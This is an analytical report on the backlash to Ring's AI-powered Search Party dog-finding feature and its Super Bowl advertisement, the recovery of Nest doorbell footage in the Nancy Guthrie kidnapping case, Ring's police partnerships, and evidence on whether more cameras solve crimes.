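Ring announced Search Party in September 2025. Someone who has lost a dog reports it in the Ring app with a photo. Ring's software analyzes the dog's breed, size, fur pattern and markings, and factors in when and where it escaped, according to David Pogue's *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, which includes an interview with Siminoff from the week after the game.

According to GeekWire, AI then scans the saved recordings from nearby outdoor Ring cameras that have the feature turned on. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets an alert and sees the clip. The owner can send the clip to the person looking for the dog, call or message them, or do nothing. The search ends after a few hours unless someone renews it.

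People using Search Party see a neighbour's video only if that neighbour shares it. Ring turned the feature on by default, though, so an eligible camera takes part in the scan until its owner switches the feature off in the app's Control Center. Many owners presumably never look there.

Siminoff told Pogue that more than 100 customers got their dogs back in the first 90 days, which fits Amazon's figure of more than one dog a day. Neither number shows how many of those dogs would have been found without Search Party.

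Familiar Faces and Community Requests also became part of the argument. Familiar Faces uses pictures that owners register of family and friends to notify them which of these people is at the door. To recognise those few people, the software has to check the face of everyone who comes into view.

Community Requests uses no AI or face recognition, according to Pogue, who calls it "a glorified tip line". Police send a notice with the time, place and details of a crime and a detective's contact information. The app shows owners what their cameras recorded during that period, and they can forward a clip or ignore the request. Ring says Search Party footage is not part of this system.

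### What viewers saw on 8 February

The advertisement cost $8 million, according to Pogue. About halfway through the 30-second ad, an animation shows beams shooting out from house after house as the cameras join the search. In Leib's *Safety and privacy for home security cameras like Ring and Nest* (2026), Bill Budington, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told ABC News he thought Ring had meant the animation to impress people but that viewers found it creepy.

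Siminoff more or less agreed about the animation. He told Pogue that he "would've changed that part" to explain that owners get an alert and choose whether to respond. This would have made the advertisement more accurate, but viewers still would not have learned from it that the scan was on by default.

He said he had not expected the backlash, because Ring had emailed tens of millions of customers about Search Party in the autumn and nobody had objected. GeekWire notes that the feature did raise privacy concerns when it launched, partly because of its default setting, but far more people watch the Super Bowl than read Ring's emails. Pogue thinks the timing mattered too, because by February many Americans had seen immigration agents use face recognition to find people, and a network of cameras looking for a dog reminded them of that.

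### From dogs to people

EFF set out the main argument against Search Party on 10 February. Ring already had one feature that could search recordings from across a neighbourhood and another that could recognise faces. EFF said it "doesn't take much to imagine" Ring combining them. An owner, or the police, could then upload a photo of a person and find out which cameras had recorded them.

Senator Edward Markey (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, made much the same argument in a letter to Amazon's chief executive the next day. He wrote that the technology behind Search Party "can just as easily search for and identify individual humans". "Just as easily" is too strong, since software that can tell dog breeds apart can't necessarily recognise faces. But Ring had already built face recognition separately. It would still have to connect this to the neighbourhood search and let people use it.

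Ring spokesperson Yassi Yarger replied that Search Party "doesn't process human biometrics or track people" and that owners decide whether to share anything, according to Axios' *Doorbell cams, surveillance tech face growing backlash* (2026). Before the advertisement ran, Siminoff had told GeekWire that Ring gives customers complete control of their data and so does not balance privacy against usefulness.

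The reply seems to describe the current product accurately, and it rebuts the claim that Ring was already using Search Party to look for people. It is a weaker answer to EFF and Markey, who were mostly talking about what Ring could do next. The word "biometrics" also leaves out some ways of searching for people. Pogue quotes the ACLU asking whether someone might search for people in T-shirts with particular political messages, which would not require face recognition. Giving customers control over their own data also doesn't protect passers-by, who haven't agreed to the recording or the scan.

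Siminoff's own statements also give the critics' prediction some support. He told Pogue that he had toyed with a similar feature for missing children and for people with dementia who have wandered off. He said Ring was "not at all actively working on it" and would first have to think about unintended consequences. According to a leaked email that 404 Media reported on 18 February, he had told employees that Search Party was "first for finding dogs" and had linked it to a goal to "zero out crime in neighborhoods".

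So Ring's founder had considered searching for people. A search for a lost grandfather, with each owner still choosing whether to share footage, is very different from a police search for a protester, but Ring would need to build much of the same software for both. Once that software existed, only Ring's policies and the law would separate the two uses.

### How the Guthrie video entered the dispute

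On Monday 9 February, the day after the game, 22.9 per cent of the online conversation about Ring concerned Flock Safety and 21.0 per cent concerned the advertisement. The figures come from *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm*, a case study by PeakMetrics, which monitors online discussion for brands. People were therefore already arguing about police access to home cameras before the FBI released anything. EFF's post and GeekWire's explanation of Search Party both appeared on Tuesday, the day of the release, and neither mentioned Guthrie.

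By Wednesday, the stories about the Nest video and Ring had begun to merge. Lutz (2026), in *Google’s breakthrough in the Nancy Guthrie case is raising uncomfortable questions*, started with the recovered video and moved on to Ring's partnerships with police. She quoted an X user who was glad of the video for the sake of the case but uneasy about Google recording everything, when "I just don't have access unless I pay". The user's complaint was that Google might still have video its own customer could not watch, which few people had been saying about Ring.

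The Federalist's *The Doorbell Camera Surveillance State Is Not Just About Finding Fido* (2026), an opinion piece published the same day, treated the two products almost as one system and misdescribed both. The writer described the Super Bowl commercial as marketing for face recognition, which Search Party does not use. The writer also thought Patel had admitted that doorbell cameras "are always recording", but Patel had said only that investigators recovered residual data. A camera that saves a short clip when someone comes to the door could have left such data behind.

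The journalist Glenn Greenwald connected the two stories more carefully in *Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest* on 13 February. He began with the advertisement and wrote that the concerns "escalated just a few days later" with the Guthrie video. He welcomed the recovery for the family's sake but asked why Google had been storing an unsubscribed customer's footage at all.

The question was reasonable, but Greenwald made the recovery look stranger than it was. Google's free service stores recent clips on its servers, though it was surprising that some of them lasted nine days. Greenwald wrote that even privacy professionals had understood that a Nest camera without a subscription would not be connected to those servers. He also reported Amazon's assurance that Search Party was only for people who opted in, but owners had to opt out.

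On 14 February ABC News was still treating the stories separately. Leib wrote of "two national news events" and put them under different headings, one on what the Ring advertisement had revealed and another on whether cameras keep footage without a subscription. The Guardian put both in one headline that day, saying that the Guthrie case and the Ring advertisement "reawaken surveillance fears". *The problem with doorbell cams* (2026), the privacy group EPIC's notice about the Guardian article, quotes EPIC's Jeramie Scott only on Ring, which he thought would keep expanding its surveillance unless Congress passed new protections.

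According to Axios, Patel then said that agents had been able to "excavate material that people would think would normally be deleted". He evidently meant to praise the investigators, but someone who had spent the previous week reading about Ring could easily have taken the remark as a warning.

Pogue listed the Nest recovery sixth among seven causes of Ring's crisis, after others including the animation, the Flock deal and the name "Search Party", which he thought sounded like a hunt for people. He argued that the recovery made it harder for companies like Ring and Google to earn trust, even though Ring had no part in it. That seems about right, because Siminoff was asking people to believe that Ring would do only what it said with their video just as they were learning that a rival's three- or six-hour limit didn't mean what they had thought.

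### What connects the two stories, and what doesn't

The recovery had very little in common with the features that people were arguing about:

| | Search Party | Community Requests | Familiar Faces | Recovery of Guthrie's video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Ring | Ring | Ring | Google |
| **Who starts it** | Someone who has lost a dog | Police | The camera's owner | Investigators |
| **Material searched** | Saved recordings from many nearby outdoor cameras | Each owner's own recordings, by the owner | Faces in view of one camera | Google's stored data from one household |
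| **Use of AI** | Matches dogs | None | Matches faces | None reported |
| **Who decides on sharing** | The camera's owner | The camera's owner | Not a sharing feature | Google or a judge |

No official has described any AI search in the recovery. Investigators knew which doorbell they wanted video from, and Google's engineers had to find out whether any was left. Search Party, by contrast, uses AI to search recordings that are easy to access when nobody knows which camera recorded the lost dog.

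Ring played a small part in the search for Guthrie. Siminoff told Pogue that police had used Community Requests, but that it was unlikely to help much because the houses are far apart and few cameras face the street. This was an ordinary public appeal for video, unrelated to Google's recovery of the Nest video.

The main connection between the recovered Nest video and Search Party is storage. Search Party scans saved recordings, so it can't search footage from a camera that saves none. Ring can store footage for up to 180 days, according to Stromberg's *The “Search Party” Backfire*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal. Ring presents Search Party as a short search for a dog that is missing now. But if a company ever offered a search for people, or a court ordered one, the retention period would determine how far back it could go.

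The Guthrie case suggests that a company may hold more video than its customers can see. That is a fair reason to mention Google's recovery in an argument about Ring's search, but not a very strong one, because leftover data is poorly suited to searching a whole neighbourhood. Google's engineers reportedly needed days to recover clips from one doorbell, whereas a system like Search Party needs recordings that software can find and read almost immediately. For mass searches, the months of video that paying customers keep on purpose are a much greater concern than residual data.

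Some critics also made police access sound easier than it is. Budington told ABC News that police now have this footage "at their fingertips", that they can simply ask Ring for it, and that Nest works similarly. Police can ask, but Ring says it discloses customers' information only when a valid legal demand requires it. Siminoff told Pogue that Ring also makes emergency disclosures, which he called very rare, though he would not say how rare.

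### How strong the reaction was

The most widely quoted measure comes from PeakMetrics. Axios reported that in the week after the advertisement nearly half of social media conversations about Ring were negative and 14 per cent were positive. PeakMetrics' own breakdown is more informative:

| Posts and articles about | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring in general | 14.1% | 48.9% | 37.0% |
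| The Super Bowl advertisement | 35.2% | 24.4% | 40.4% |
| Flock Safety | 4.4% | 61.4% | 34.2% |

The advertisement did fairly well on this measure. Much of the discussion about it took place on the day of the game and the day before, when PeakMetrics says people were enthusiastic about finding lost pets. The mood changed as people turned from the advertisement to Ring's dealings with the police.

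PeakMetrics attributes the overall negativity "almost entirely" to Flock, but its figures do not support this. On 13 February, the day after the deal ended, Flock-related content reached 40.2 per cent of all mentions. Even if Flock's share had been that high all week, about 41 per cent of the remaining mentions would still have been negative. People had other reasons to dislike Ring. About one mention in six contained boycott or cancellation language, some of it in a viral thread that also included calls to cancel Spotify and avoid Starbucks.

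It is hard to see any effect of the Guthrie video in these numbers. PeakMetrics recorded the most discussion on 10 February, the day the FBI released the video, so the video may have added to the peak. But PeakMetrics attributes the peak to coverage of police access, data sharing and immigration enforcement, and does not mention Guthrie. It calls EFF's description of Search Party as a "surveillance nightmare" the turning point. Neither that description nor the video can have caused the turn, because both were published on Tuesday and the conversation had turned by Monday.

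The figures also have the usual weaknesses of social media data. They cover only people who chose to post, on platforms where angry posts spread easily, and software probably did much of the sorting into positive and negative. PeakMetrics rated 6.2 per cent of the accounts as likely bots, which is low for a big brand that week, but posts from those accounts got about two and a half times as many retweets as others. PeakMetrics also sells this kind of monitoring, so it benefits from a dramatic case study. The figures don't measure what a typical Ring owner thought, and no representative poll on the advertisement appears to be available.

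Evidence about what customers did is even weaker. Axios found people posting about destroying their Ring cameras and Reddit users who said they were asking for refunds, but these are anecdotes, and a few such posts can attract a lot of attention. Ring does not appear to have published any figures on cancellations, returns or sales for the period. There is some reason to doubt that many customers left, since Axios notes that Ring reported record sales in the same month of 2019 that news broke about hackers getting into its doorbells.

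### The end of the Flock deal

Under the plan that Ring and Flock abandoned on 12 February, Flock would have helped run Community Requests by verifying and recording police requests. Critics feared that clips that owners sent to local police might end up with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Fortune, Flock says that it has no partnership with ICE, but that police departments own the data they collect and it cannot stop them from sharing it with federal agencies.

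The companies said the work would have taken too much time and money. That may be true, but the backlash probably also played a part. Ring cancelled the project four days after the advertisement, when Flock was attracting some of the most hostile comment, and a difficult engineering project is much easier to give up once it has become an embarrassment. Neither company has said that the backlash influenced the decision, and no internal document about it seems to be public.

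The Guthrie video probably mattered less to the case against Flock, which was about where footage might go after an owner shared it. People had been making that case since before the FBI released the video, and it was no stronger because deleted video had survived on Google's servers.

The cancellation changed little for Ring's customers, since the connection had never launched. Police can still send Community Requests through Axon, the maker of Tasers, which confirms that each request comes from a real police department. Siminoff told Pogue that Ring and Axon don't pay each other. The internet rights group Fight for the Future also objects to the Axon partnership on its campaign page *Ring = ICE*, because of Axon's ties to the federal border authorities.

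### The letters from Congress

Markey's letter of 11 February was mainly about Familiar Faces. He used Amazon's answers to an earlier letter to argue that the feature protects camera owners but not the people they film. Owners choose whether to turn it on and can keep face data indefinitely. Visitors have no such choice, and anyone who wants their face deleted has to ask each device's owner. Markey called on Amazon to end the feature.

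Senator Markey did not mention Guthrie or Nest when he wrote to Amazon, although the FBI had released the video the day before. This isn't surprising, since he was writing about Amazon's products. Senator Markey's office (2026) lists letters about Ring going back to 2019, and the Super Bowl gave him a larger audience for an argument he was already making.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026), an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Siminoff on 26 February. His objection was closer to how Search Party works. He argued that owners had given "only passive consent" to the scanning, because Ring had enabled it for them and turning it off took six steps. He also worried about cameras near clinics, schools and courthouses, where a record of who came and went could be especially sensitive.

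Krishnamoorthi asked for Ring's policies on storing footage and giving it to police, an explanation of whether it trains AI on personal information, and any documents about using Search Party to identify people. He set a deadline of 12 March. As the senior Democrat on a subcommittee that Republicans controlled, he could not by himself compel Ring to comply.

He did not mention Guthrie either, although he asked about storage more than two weeks after the FBI's release. Journalists and commentators had connected the two stories, but these letters to Amazon and Ring were only about Ring.

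Stromberg says the advertisement prompted a package of bills in Minnesota, including one to ban geofence and keyword warrants. But her references date the bills to the legislature's 2025 session, so lawmakers probably drafted them before the Super Bowl and found the public more interested afterward. As she describes it, the ban would not clearly stop police from asking for video from every camera on a street.

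### Search Party in late 2026

Ring has kept Search Party. Siminoff told Pogue in February that he did not intend to shut it down, and by September the company was preparing to expand it. Wilmot (2026) reported in *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates* that Search Party for Dogs would arrive in the United Kingdom in October, along with Ring's neighbourhood forum.

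The bigger change is to how Ring stores video. On 26 August Ring announced Throw Away the Key Encryption, or TAKE, which it began rolling out in September and intends to make the default for all customers. Until then, Ring's cloud services could read the video they stored unless a customer had chosen end-to-end encryption, which disables some features. Ring's technical paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes the system. Each camera encrypts its video with keys that change every five minutes. Ring gets a copy of the keys, can use it only for features the customer has turned on, and deletes it after 24 hours. The customer's phone keeps its own keys. If a feature later needs an older recording, the app can temporarily share the key with Ring for that purpose.

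If Search Party follows the same rules as the features in the paper, Ring could scan the last day's recordings much as before but would need help from the owner's app to search older ones. A day of video is probably enough when looking for a dog that escaped that morning, but searching six months of everyone's video would be far harder.

Privacy groups disagree about how much TAKE is worth. Fight for the Future calls it "a big security improvement" and a victory for people who had campaigned against Ring. *Cold TAKE* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), an EFF article, accepts that it may be a "speed bump" for anyone seeking full access to video, but argues that doorbell owners should demand much more. *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* (Gil, 2026) focuses on the likely effect on law enforcement. Ring cannot hand over readable video once it has deleted the key.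 Amazon did not mention the Super Bowl or the Guthrie case when it announced the change, so it is unclear how much either influenced it.

TAKE would have made a recovery like Google's much harder. Suppose Guthrie had owned a Ring doorbell with a subscription and TAKE, and it had uploaded a clip at 1:47 a.m. When her family called 911 just after noon, Ring could still have read the clip for nearly 14 more hours, and police could have made an emergency request for it. After that, they would have needed a key from her phone, from a relative who shared the camera or from one of her backups. If the system works as Ring describes, its engineers could not have watched the clip on day nine, even if they had recovered all of its data.

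## Whether the case shows that more cameras would solve more crimes

The doorbell video helped the investigation, but the Guthrie case is weak evidence that more cameras would have solved it. The clips gave investigators a physical description and a backpack they could identify, and prompted thousands of calls, yet nine months later they had not publicly named a suspect. Guthrie's house already had more than one camera, but investigators had no saved video on the first afternoon. Wider research suggests that cameras help police solve some crimes, mainly in places with many cameras.

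### What Siminoff and Langley claimed

Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, said in an interview published on 3 March that police might already have solved the case if Guthrie's home had had more cameras (Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He also said that the existing video appeared to be the best evidence of what had happened.

Garrett Langley, the chief executive of Flock Safety, seems to have gone further in August. Boggs (2026), in *Flock founder says technology would have helped find Nancy Guthrie*, summarised him as claiming that Flock's cameras would have solved the case, although the headline is more cautious. About a week later, Langley told Fox News that Flock could have helped solve it, according to Mediaite's *Flock CEO Punches Back Against Critics on Fox News*. That claim is hard to dispute, because almost any extra evidence could have helped. For Flock's cameras to have solved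 the case, the kidnapper would have had to drive past one in a car that police could trace to him.

Both men had a commercial interest in what they recommended. Siminoff's company sells cameras and subscriptions, and IBTimes UK's *Ring CEO Faces Backlash After Suggesting More Cameras* reported that critics pointed this out soon after the interview. Langley's company, Flock, sells number-plate readers to police, and he made his claim in the same week that it announced tighter rules for police who search its data (Fortune, 2026). Both companies were being criticized over privacy at the time, so a famous unsolved kidnapping was a useful example for them.

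More cameras might still have helped in this case. The person at Guthrie's door wore a mask and tampered with the one camera he could see. A camera further from the door might have recorded him before he put the mask on, or filmed his vehicle. Investigators can get a name much faster from a number plate than from a picture of a masked man. Residential roads are fairly empty at two on a Sunday morning, so a plate reader on the right road might have given them a short list of cars to check.

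### What the video gave investigators

The FBI's Operational Technology Division worked out the suspect's height and build from the footage, according to North Platte Post's *FBI releases description of Guthrie kidnapping suspect; reward increased* (2026). A very large number of American men share his average build and roughly average height. The Ozark Trail backpack was a better lead because only Walmart sells the brand, as Michigan Public noted. By 17 February, Nanos was saying that his department was working with Walmart's management, according to a CNN transcript (2026). Nobody has announced that this identified a buyer.

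The release of the video seems to have nearly tripled the rate of calls to the sheriff's department. The department received more than 4,000 calls in the following day, compared with an average of about 1,500 a day before then. News of a detention on the evening of the release probably prompted some of the calls too. The FBI separately counted more than 13,000 tips by the time it published its description.

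The video may also show that the kidnapper planned ahead. FOX 26 Houston's *Men detained in Nancy Guthrie investigation seek millions from sheriff's office* reports that the sheriff's department said on 31 July that the two recovered videos "may be from two separate days" and that the man had taken steps to prepare. Earlier anonymous reports concerned only a still picture. If the department is right, a clip may have survived on Google's servers for weeks after it expired.

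*Search for Nancy Guthrie descends onto rugged desert terrain* (O'Neil, 2026) called the images the first significant break in the case, but noted that they did not show the person's face or what happened to Guthrie. The images also gave investigators at least one false lead. The FBI said a glove found about two miles from the house appeared to match the gloves in the video. DNA from it matched nobody in the FBI's national database, and investigators eventually traced it to a local restaurant worker.

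More recent developments have had little to do with the video. CP24 reports that human remains were found in the desert in August, though a senior official did not believe they were connected to the case, and that investigators found a ransom text in September not credible. At the end of October the sheriff's department said investigators had travelled to Florida to discuss DNA analysis with scientists. They have also turned to genetic genealogy, which looks for relatives of an unknown person in public family-tree databases. If the case is solved that way, the video may still help confirm that the police have the right man.

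### The men whom police detained and released

Hours after the FBI released the video, deputies stopped Carlos Palazuelos, a delivery driver, about 60 miles south of Tucson. Officers searched the Rio Rico house he shared with his wife and mother-in-law, and released him without charge around midnight.

The video very probably played a part in the police stop of Palazuelos. According to Bisoondial, in *Hunt for Nancy Guthrie's kidnapper continues as detained man speaks out*, an investigator attributed the stop to an anonymous tip that followed the video's release. Palazuelos said officers told him that "my eyes and my eyelashes looked the same" as those of the man in the footage. His mother-in-law said investigators showed her the video, This Is Tucson reported. But the search warrant application is under seal, so it is unclear what other evidence the police had.

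In early August, lawyers for Palazuelos and two relatives filed a notice of claim, the step before a lawsuit, against the sheriff's department. They asked for $3.25 million in total:

| Claimant | Complaint | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos Palazuelos | Arrest at gunpoint and seven to eight hours in custody | $2.5 million |
| Daniel Maddox | Handcuffs and armed guard outside the family home | $500,000 |
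| Josefina Maddox, the homeowner | Damage during the search | $250,000 |

The lawyers allege that the police obtained the warrant with "false or baseless evidence", according to KGUN 9. They also allege that the department called Palazuelos a "person of interest" and refused to clear his name, and that strangers have since followed and photographed the family. FOX 26 Houston could not immediately get a response from the department.

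On 13 February a SWAT team raided the Tucson home that Luke Daley shares with his 77-year-old mother. Police questioned both for hours and released them without charge. Daley thinks police picked him because people on social media had said he looked like the man in the video, according to TV Insider's *Man Detained With Mother in SWAT Raid Speaks Out* (2026). He does not see the resemblance, and no official appears to have confirmed his explanation. The sheriff's department has since confirmed that neither Daley nor Palazuelos was involved, according to the entertainment news article *Nancy Guthrie case*.

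The police decided whom to stop and how, but the detentions still show a drawback of camera footage that Siminoff and Langley leave out. A picture of a masked man can lead thousands of people to guess who he is, and most of those guesses must be wrong. More footage of the same kind would probably have produced more tips about innocent people, whereas footage of a clear face or a number plate might have ruled them out quickly.

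### Whether more cameras would have changed this case

Siminoff's remark omits the other cameras Guthrie already had. Neither Google nor the police have announced any footage from them. An extra camera is much less useful if nobody has saved its footage.

He does not distinguish between having a camera, paying to keep its video, and a company still holding video that the customer can no longer see. The table compares what investigators could have expected in each case, assuming that the camera recorded the intruder and uploaded the clip before he removed the camera.

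| Equipment | Available on the afternoon of 1 February | Available on 10 February |
|---|---|---|
| Nest doorbell without a subscription, as Guthrie had | Nothing in the app | The clips that Google's engineers recovered |
| Nest doorbell with Google's Standard plan | The clip, and any others from the past 30 days | The same clip |
| Ring doorbell without a subscription | Nothing | Nothing, by Siminoff's account |
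| Extra Nest camera facing the drive, without a subscription | Nothing in the app | Only what engineers could recover |
| Extra Nest camera facing the drive, with the Standard plan | Possibly a vehicle or an unmasked face | The same clip |

A subscription to the doorbell she already had would have made the most certain difference. Investigators could have seen the masked man on the first day and published his picture nine days earlier, while neighbours' memories were fresh and other people's cameras still held footage from that night. If he had also come to the door on 11 January, that clip would have been in the app too, and Guthrie or her family might have noticed it that month. The footage still would not have shown his face.

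Siminoff told Pogue that when a Ring customer deletes a video, a script overwrites it instantly. Pogue concluded that no footage would have been recoverable if Guthrie had owned a Ring. This is awkward for Siminoff, who called the recovered footage the best evidence in the case. It exists because Google's systems did not overwrite it instantly, as he says Ring's would have. Ring's approach is better for privacy but would have been worse for this investigation.

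Siminoff's remark that few cameras in Guthrie's area face the street partly supports him, since the area could have more. But doorbells on houses set far back from the road would mostly film the front paths. The sheriff's department used Ring's app to ask residents for video of vehicles, pedestrians and anything unusual from 1 January to 2 February, according to Fox News. Siminoff said in March that a Ring user had reported video of a suspicious car two and a half miles away. No official appears to have publicly linked the car to the kidnapping.

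The area also already had plate readers. ABC Tech's *How tech is being used in Nancy Guthrie disappearance investigation* (2026), a copy of a Fox News article, reported more than 200 in the wider Tucson area and said that Flock's cameras covered some places, including South Tucson. Investigators could search the readers' records for the hours around the kidnapping. They may have found something and not disclosed it, or there may have been no reader on the kidnapper's route. Langley's claim is therefore about having more Flock cameras on particular roads, and nobody has said publicly which roads the kidnapper used.

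Flock's new retention period also weakens the claim a little. The company is cutting its standard period from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence tied to a case number. Seven days would have been long enough for police to get records from the night of the kidnapping, because they were at the house the next day. But a record of a car from 11 January would have expired on 18 January, two weeks before anyone knew it mattered, rather than on 10 February under the old rule.

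### What research says about cameras and crime

A single kidnapping case, solved or not, can't settle whether cameras solve crimes in general. Deterring crime is also a separate question from solving it, because a camera that fails to deter a burglar may still help to catch him.

The best evidence on prevention concerns public CCTV. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 evaluations that compared places with cameras to similar places without them. Crime fell by about 13 per cent relative to the comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes in which someone watched the screens did better than those that only recorded, and a home doorbell is much more like the second kind.

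In *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, Ashby (2017) studied 251,195 crimes on Britain's railways. Investigators had video in 45 per cent of all cases and useful video in 29 per cent. Police were more likely to solve a crime when they had useful video, for nearly every type of offence. This supports Siminoff's general point better than the Guthrie case does. But the study was not an experiment, and police may look harder for video in cases they already have a good chance of solving. Railway stations also have far more cameras than the Catalina Foothills, and staff whose job includes keeping the recordings.

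The evidence on doorbell cameras is thinner. Ring used to promote a 2015 trial in a Los Angeles neighbourhood, where it installed doorbells on about a tenth of the homes and reported a 55 per cent fall in burglaries. Harris (2018) examined the claim for MIT Technology Review and found that the same neighbourhood had more burglaries in 2017 than in any of the previous seven years. Small neighbourhoods have few burglaries, so a large percentage change can easily be due to chance. In 2020 NBC News asked 40 police agencies that had partnered with Ring about the results. Thirteen said Ring footage had led to no arrests, another thirteen confirmed some arrests, and most of the others did not know. This suggests that many departments were not measuring whether the partnership worked, though the survey was not a controlled study.

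Flock's own figures are much more impressive but harder to interpret. Flock Safety (2026) estimates that it assisted in 20 per cent of solved cases where police use its cameras. A company spokesman, Josh Thomas, told the programme carried by WGBH that Flock helps solve 800,000 to a million crimes a year, or "20 to 25 percent of all reported crime in America". That count and percentage are inconsistent. Americans reported roughly seven million violent and property crimes to the police in 2024, so a million would be about 14 per cent, and less if the total included minor offences. "Helped" is also vague, since police might have solved many of the same cases without a plate reader.

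Critics can also choose their examples. Van Pelt's *3,466 Searches, Zero Hits* describes a nine-week search for a missing Wisconsin teenager in which police in 23 states searched Flock's system more than 2,000 times for the wrong plate. A woman at a truck stop in Nebraska eventually spotted the girl. The account comes from a site that campaigns against Flock, and a single failure, like a single rescue, is little evidence of the overall success rate. The case does show that a large network's usefulness depends on the information police enter.

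### The Idaho and Brown University cases

In the article based on his interview with Siminoff, Pogue credits Community Requests with helping to solve two notorious cases. Video mattered in both, but he oversimplifies the role of Community Requests.

The first case is the murder of four University of Idaho students in November 2022. Ring then had an earlier tool for requesting video, which it closed in 2024 before launching Community Requests. The police affidavit supporting Bryan Kohberger's arrest relied on neighbourhood video of a white car, phone records and DNA from a knife sheath. It is unclear how much of the video came through Ring's tool. In OPB's *How recent shifts in DNA sleuthing might help investigators* (2026), Kathleen Corrado, a forensic scientist at Syracuse University, uses the same case as an example of what genetic genealogy can do. Kohberger pleaded guilty in 2025, so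 no jury weighed the evidence.

The other is the shooting at Brown University in December 2025. Ring said seven camera owners answered a police request with 168 videos, one of which helped police identify a key witness. The witness described the suspect's car, and Rhode Island's attorney general credited him with breaking the case open. Providence's police chief credited Flock's cameras with helping to locate the suspect, according to the CNN report carried by KVIA. These accounts are compatible, since home video may have led police to the witness, the witness to the car, and Flock's plate readers to the suspect. But if Ring and Flock each count the case as a success, their totals will overstate what either product does alone.

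In both cases a car was an important link, and police had other evidence connecting it to a person. By contrast, no official has publicly identified a vehicle in the Guthrie investigation.

### The same video for any lawful demand

The recovery was good for the investigation, but the strongest privacy argument is that a company cannot keep only the clips that will later help find a kidnapped woman, because it does not know in advance which those are. To be sure of having Guthrie's video on day nine, it would have to keep every customer's video for at least that long. The same warrant process would then apply whether police were investigating a kidnapping, a minor theft or an offence that many people think should not be a crime. Most of the people in the footage would be visitors, neighbours and delivery drivers who had no say in whether it was recorded, kept or given to police. Lutz raised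 the same concern about secondary uses of cloud video and advised against storing video in the cloud at all.

Laws and governments can also change while video is stored, and some officials will misuse any system they can search. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents involving license plate readers, including officers who stalked romantic partners. KVIA describes a Georgia police chief who used plate data to stalk and harass people. These examples apply only partly to doorbells, because police can usually search plate records themselves but must go through a judge, the owner or the company to get home video. This protects owners as long as the judge and the company do their jobs.

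Langley replies that privacy cannot be the only priority, and he is surely right that a victim's family would agree. But his view on how long to keep data is closer to his critics' than the argument over Guthrie suggests. According to Shortform's *Flock CEO Garrett Langley on Controversy, "Surveillance State" Claims, and Privacy* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, he said that seven days of data is enough for 90 per cent of the crimes police solve, while homicides and other serious cases may need longer. He also called the 48-hour limit favoured by groups such as the ACLU reasonable.

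If Google's free service had openly kept clips for two days instead of a few hours, investigators could have had the video of the masked man at Guthrie's door on the first afternoon, because her family called 911 the same day. Google also would not have needed to hold anything its customer couldn't see. A two-day limit would still have lost any clip from the earlier visit.
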